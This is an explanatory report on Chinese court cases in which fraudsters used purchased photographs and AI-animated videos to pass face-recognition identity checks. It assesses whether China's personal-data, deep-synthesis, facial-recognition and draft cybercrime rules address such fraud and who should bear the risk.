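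The Guangzhou Internet Court handled a suit about defeated face checks. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* calls it China's first civil public-interest lawsuit involving face recognition. A man surnamed Zheng bought photographs matching particular identity numbers for 15 to 20 yuan each, and three others bought data from his group for 50 to 100 yuan per photograph. They used forged videos to unblock accounts and pass real-name checks. The four illegally handled more than 2,000 pieces of personal information and made over US$15,000. They received fines and prison terms of 12 to 14 months.

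BTW Media does not identify the plaintiff or say what the civil judgment required. It is also inconsistent about Zheng's role, saying first that he made the videos and later that he supplied photographs. The article is therefore weak evidence for the details of the case, though it is good evidence that the case existed.

In October 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a judgment in the case of two defendants, surnamed Zhang and Wang. They had obtained strangers' photographs and identity data through a foreign social app and used forged videos to enter nearly 30 shopping accounts. They sold the owners' delivery addresses and information about what was in their shopping carts, and also charged customers for false real-name verification.

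The court found that the defendants had infringed many people's personal-information rights and harmed the public interest. It ordered them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan in damages, according to the commentary in 法治日报. This is about 200 yuan per account. Damages under the Personal Information Protection Law can be based on either the victims' losses or the offender's profits, and such a precise figure may reflect the profits the court could document.

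Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, told China National Radio that such a case should not be judged only by the individual losses. Once someone has used a forged face to open an account, she explained, the owner may also lose money or control of the account, or have their identity used elsewhere. The sum awarded seems small given those risks. Neither the broadcast nor the commentary names the plaintiff, so it is unclear whether prosecutors brought this suit.

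Zhang and Wang's case may be separate from that of the four men whom Hangzhou police arrested in August 2024, and nothing published connects the two. Both groups broke into accounts and sold what they found, but the AI Incident Database lists the four men as Zhang, Wu, Hu and Hu. The one shared surname, Zhang, is among the most common in China. The sums also differ widely, with reported profits of nearly 200,000 yuan for the four men and damages of 5,857 yuan in the civil case.

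### What the national figures count

In August 2023 the ministry announced that police had solved 79 cases and arrested 515 people. These figures cover more than defeated face checks, although they often appear in discussions of them. Shine's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* described a campaign against fraud using face-swapping technology, which would include cases like the Wenzhou video call, where no app checked anyone's face.

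The ministry has published newer statistics, but none that count this offence separately. At the July 2026 press conference, Jiang identified three main types of AI-enabled crime, including the use of forged identities to enter government and company systems and steal information or property. He gave a case count for only one type, AI-generated rumours, with more than 170 cases in the first half of the year. In September the ministry reported over 4,100 personal-information cases and 3,900 hacking cases so far in 2026, but did not say how many involved a forged face.

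To count defeated face checks, the ministry would have to record how each crime was committed as well as the offence charged. A breakdown by charge alone would put the Rugao defendants under personal information offences and the Huangpu defendants under computer crime, while Fu could appear under personal information offences, credit card fraud or both.

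## What rules followed, and would they have stopped these cases?

To pass a face check, a forger needs a stranger's photograph and identity data, a tool that animates the photograph, and a service that accepts the result. Since 2021, Chinese authorities have issued or drafted rules on all three. Police had caught the Shanghai and Hefei offenders before the first of these rules took effect.

| Rule | Issued by | In force |
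|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | National legislature | 1 November 2021 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), industry ministry, Ministry of Public Security | 10 January 2023 |
| Facial recognition measures | CAC, Ministry of Public Security | 1 June 2025 |
| National online identity service measures | Ministry of Public Security, CAC and four other bodies | 15 July 2025 |
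| AI labelling measures | CAC, Ministry of Public Security and two other bodies | 1 September 2025 |
| Cybercrime prevention law | Ministry of Public Security (draft of January 2026) | Not enacted |

### Photographs and identity data

The Personal Information Protection Law treats a face as sensitive data. A company may handle such data only for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, and if it relies on the person's consent, it must ask for that consent separately. People's Daily described a home-renovation firm whose shop cameras secretly recorded customers' faces so that every branch could see who had visited before and how they had bargained. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said this plainly broke the notice-and-consent rule.

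A consent rule can restrain a firm like that, but the traders who sold ID photos to the Jiaozhou gang were already breaking the law. The rule is more useful earlier, because it limits how much face data legitimate companies, such as lending and recruitment platforms, hold and can lose.

The facial recognition measures also limit storage, according to CSET's English translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). Under Article 8, face data must stay on the device that captured it unless the person separately consents or another law provides otherwise, and companies may keep it only as long as they need it. Under Article 15, any organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days. These limits may reduce future leaks, but they don't remove the photographs that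 traders have been reselling for years.

### Tools that animate a face

The deep synthesis provisions cover services that generate, replace or manipulate faces, so they apply to software that makes a portrait blink. The final text requires providers to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs (Article 10), and to carry out a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces (Article 15). App stores must check that the assessment exists (Article 13).

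Article 14 requires a service that edits faces to remind its user to inform the person pictured and obtain their separate consent. The service does not have to confirm that the user has done this, so a forger can ignore the reminder.

Article 9 requires providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish. But a forger with a phone card in someone else's name, like those the Hefei group's customers registered, could open an account with a lawful generator under a false identity.

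Articles 16 to 18 require providers to mark what their services produce, add a conspicuous label where a generated face could mislead the public, and keep logs. They also prohibit anyone from removing the marks. The 2025 labelling measures set out how to apply visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

Labels mainly help human viewers. Face-check software would have to be built to look for them. Metadata is also attached to a video file, whereas an app that receives an injected video treats it as a live camera feed. The logs are more promising, because they could help police trace a forger who used a Chinese service.

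CAC's explanation of the January 2022 draft, reproduced in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), cited illegal content, damaged reputations and fraud by impersonation. CAC did not present the provisions as a response to defeated face checks, although Xinhua Daily Telegraph had published its article on the Shanghai case ten months before the draft. The final version added a duty to maintain systems against telecom and online fraud.

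On 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli of the Ministry of Public Security answered a question about face-swapping and deepfakes by discussing both forged identities and the supervision of AI services. He said the authorities had carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of the year and taken over 30 enforcement actions, including warnings, orders to make corrections and shutdowns, Science and Technology Daily reported. He did not say how many concerned face-editing tools.

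He also announced work on a security review system for AI, meant to prevent criminal misuse, and on safety standards for AI-generated code and synthetic images. The national anti-fraud app now lets people upload a suspicious video, recording or picture and test it for signs of AI. That could help someone who receives a call from an impostor posing as a friend, but not someone whose face a forger is using to pass a platform's identity check without their knowledge.

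### The face check itself

Article 10 is the most relevant part of the facial recognition measures. A company may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method can achieve the same purpose or meet the same business need. It must offer another reasonable and convenient option to anyone who refuses a face check. The article makes an exception where other national rules govern face verification.

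Article 10 requires platforms to offer an alternative to face checks. This protects people who don't want to share their facial data, but it does not require two forms of proof. A platform can comply by letting each user choose between a face check and, say, a bank card. The payment platform in the Nanjing case would have had to offer an alternative, but Fu could still have used the face check.

The rest of the measures mostly cover privacy and the protection of stored data. Article 14 calls for encryption, access control and intrusion detection, but no article mentions liveness checks or injected video. The closest is Article 9, which requires companies to assess beforehand whether their safeguards are effective and match the risk, and to repeat the assessment after a major security incident. A regulator could argue that a successful forgery is such an incident, although the article does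 not define the term.

Official explanations of the measures had a similar emphasis. In *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*, Wang (2025) reports that a CAC official cited the security of face data and public attention to it. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) presented the measures as a response to privacy concerns. People's Daily did mention criminals who combined leaked faces with face-swapping, and cited a group that Zhejiang police discovered in the summer of 2024. The date and province fit the Hangzhou arrests, but the newspaper did not name the city.

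Police have also tested the security of face recognition and liveness checks in messaging, gaming, financial and other online services. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), all from Beijing's police force, describe the tests in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究*. Police organised them with national laboratories as part of their campaign against face-swapping crime, and had services fix the weaknesses they found. Of all the official measures, this one most directly targets the failure in these cases. Gao and colleagues don't report how many services failed or whether police tested them again.

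China issued national standards for remote face recognition systems in 2020 and for the security of face data in 2022. Both are recommended, so companies do not have to follow them unless another rule or a contract makes them binding. Gao and colleagues complain more generally that China's AI rules are hard to enforce because they lack concrete operating standards.

### The national online identity service

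Article 11 of the facial recognition measures encourages companies to verify people through state channels, including the national online identity service. A user proves their identity to the government once and receives a digital credential. An app can then use the service to confirm who the user is without collecting their identity documents.

In the pilot version, applicants held their identity card against the phone, which read the chip, and also passed a face check. Needing the physical card would have been a serious obstacle to a forger who had only a photograph and an identity number. But the service is voluntary, so a forger can avoid it on any platform that also accepts an ordinary face check.

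The main objection is that the service concentrates information in the hands of the state. When the government published draft rules in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that it could let the authorities monitor everything a person does online. Officials replied that the service is voluntary and reduces the amount of personal data companies collect. Article 11 encourages its use to reduce that collection.

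The reply deals with leaks from companies better than with Lao's concern about the state. Its point that use is voluntary may also become less reassuring. A draft law against online abuse, published in July 2026, would have platforms re-check suspicious accounts through the identity service "or other means". The draft cybercrime law has a similar clause. Neither would make the service compulsory, but both would give platforms more reason to adopt it.

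### The draft cybercrime law

The Ministry of Public Security published the draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law on 31 January 2026, after the law had spent five years on the legislative agenda, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. Legislators had not taken it up by mid-February, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. In July, Jiang said the ministry was still working to advance it. In November, a People's Daily review of the year's internet legislation did not mention it.

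The draft law aims to cut off criminals' supplies, such as anonymous phone cards and bank accounts, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). In an attached explanation, the ministry conceded that punishing individual cases after the fact was not enough, and that police often struggled to act against groups that supply other criminals because the law gave them no clear basis.

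No clause mentions face checks, but several describe what the offenders did. Article 11 would ban using false identity information to open phone cards, bank accounts or payment accounts. Article 12 would ban obtaining online services in another person's name. It would also ban trading in accounts, holding large numbers of other people's accounts without good reason, and helping to unblock accounts that a platform has lawfully blocked, which is what the Rugao defendants did.

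Article 14 lists forbidden tools, such as equipment for controlling phone cards in bulk. Software for defeating face checks is not on the list, but provincial police and other regulators could add tools made specifically for online crime or for evading regulation.

The fines could be much larger than those in the Huangpu case. For breaches of the real-name rules, police could fine offenders up to ten times their illegal gains, or up to 200,000 yuan if the gains were below 20,000 yuan. Serious offenders would still face prosecution. The administrative penalties would matter most for small sellers whose gains fall below the criminal threshold for infringing personal information.

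Article 16 would require services to re-check users' identities, especially when an account's activity is abnormal, and to restrict accounts that fail. This could catch some sold accounts once the buyer starts using them differently. But the article does not specify a method. If a platform only asks for another face check, whoever made the original video can make a second one.

Critics fear the draft would lead to more surveillance and censorship and give China jurisdiction over conduct abroad. Article 51, for example, would require network operators to give police technical interfaces and help with decryption. NPC Observer refers readers to an analysis of these concerns by the website China Law Translate.

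### Testing the rules against the cases

The Huangpu case is the best test of the rules already in force. The two Wangs verified accounts between October 2025 and January 2026, when every rule in the table except the cybercrime law applied. They still got at least 230 accounts past the check. The rules may have stopped other forgers, who would not appear in court reports, but they did not reliably keep forgeries from passing the check.

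The Jiaozhou case shows the limits of regulating tools. The duties to label videos, assess software and keep logs apply to services operating in China, but this gang used foreign AI tools. The draft cybercrime law would also cover foreign providers that serve users in China, and Article 53 would let CAC block those that assist cybercrime. Blocking might slow some offenders down, but this gang was already buying its data through a foreign chat service, so it would probably have looked for a way around the block.

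Article 18 of the draft, which provides for caps on how many accounts a person may open, would also have had little effect. If each of the 50,000 seized videos showed a different person, the gang's 80,000 accounts averaged about 1.6 per person across all the platforms it used.

Platforms could have made the Jiaozhou registrations much harder by requiring proof that the video came from a real camera or that the applicant held the physical identity card. Some users would struggle with these checks because their phones are too old to sign a camera picture or read a chip, or because they have lost their card or need help with the steps. Platforms would have to offer these people another way to verify their identity and protect it just as well, because forgers would try it too.

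### Who should bear the risk?

Wei Jiaqi, the security expert, told Science and Technology Daily that the risks of the technology must not simply be passed on to ordinary users. He wants platforms and their technical suppliers to keep improving their checks, and regulators to improve standards and testing. Xu Jia, the prosecutor in the Nanjing case, also blamed the platform. A good argument for this position is that the platform chooses the check and can change it, while the person whose face a forger uses may not have an account there.

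The argument for limiting companies' liability is based on cost and on what they can reasonably prevent. CAC took some of this into account when it revised its 2023 draft of the facial recognition measures, and Baker McKenzie's *China* describes changes meant to avoid excessive restraints on business. The draft cybercrime law would base each company's duties on its type of service, size and abilities. A small platform that buys its check from a supplier may not be able to match a large bank's defences.

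The draft would still move more risk onto companies. Those that fail to verify users properly could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or 5 million in serious cases. Article 63 would make them liable, according to their fault, for losses that victims of cybercrime suffer as a result. Article 64 would allow prosecutors and other bodies to bring public-interest lawsuits against them. In the Hangzhou civil case, by contrast, the court ordered the forgers to pay.

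A separate bill on public-interest lawsuits would expressly let prosecutors sue in cases involving telecom fraud or the unlawful handling of personal information. CCTV News reported that a spokesman for the legislature described these changes in June 2026, before the bill's second reading.

Victims may find it difficult to prove that a platform was at fault. They can show that it accepted a forged face, but only the platform knows which defences it had and how often they failed. In claims over the handling of personal data, the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. The draft cybercrime law has no such rule for the duties it would impose.

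### The gaps that experts named in 2022

When Xinhua reported on the Hefei arrests in April 2022, Chen Jihong, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, identified two gaps in the law. It banned forgeries that infringed a person's rights over their image but did not spell out which uses of the technology were acceptable, and it left unclear when collecting or buying other people's biometric data became a crime. Chen wanted rules on the limits of lawful use and on security assessments, and heavier consequences for abuse.

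The deep synthesis provisions filled much of the first gap nine months later by imposing duties on consent, labels and assessments. The Rugao judgment of July 2022 filled part of the second gap, but courts still have no explicit threshold for face data.

Qiu Huijun, an engineer at a national industrial security institute, had asked for a clear division of responsibility among developers, operators and data suppliers, and for controls matched to the risk of each use. The draft cybercrime law would settle some questions of responsibility if passed, but risk-based controls remain largely a proposal. Gao and colleagues called for them again in 2025, and in October 2026 Wei was still urging regulators to set graded requirements for identity checks, financial transactions and access to personal data, so that services would not rely too heavily on a single biometric.
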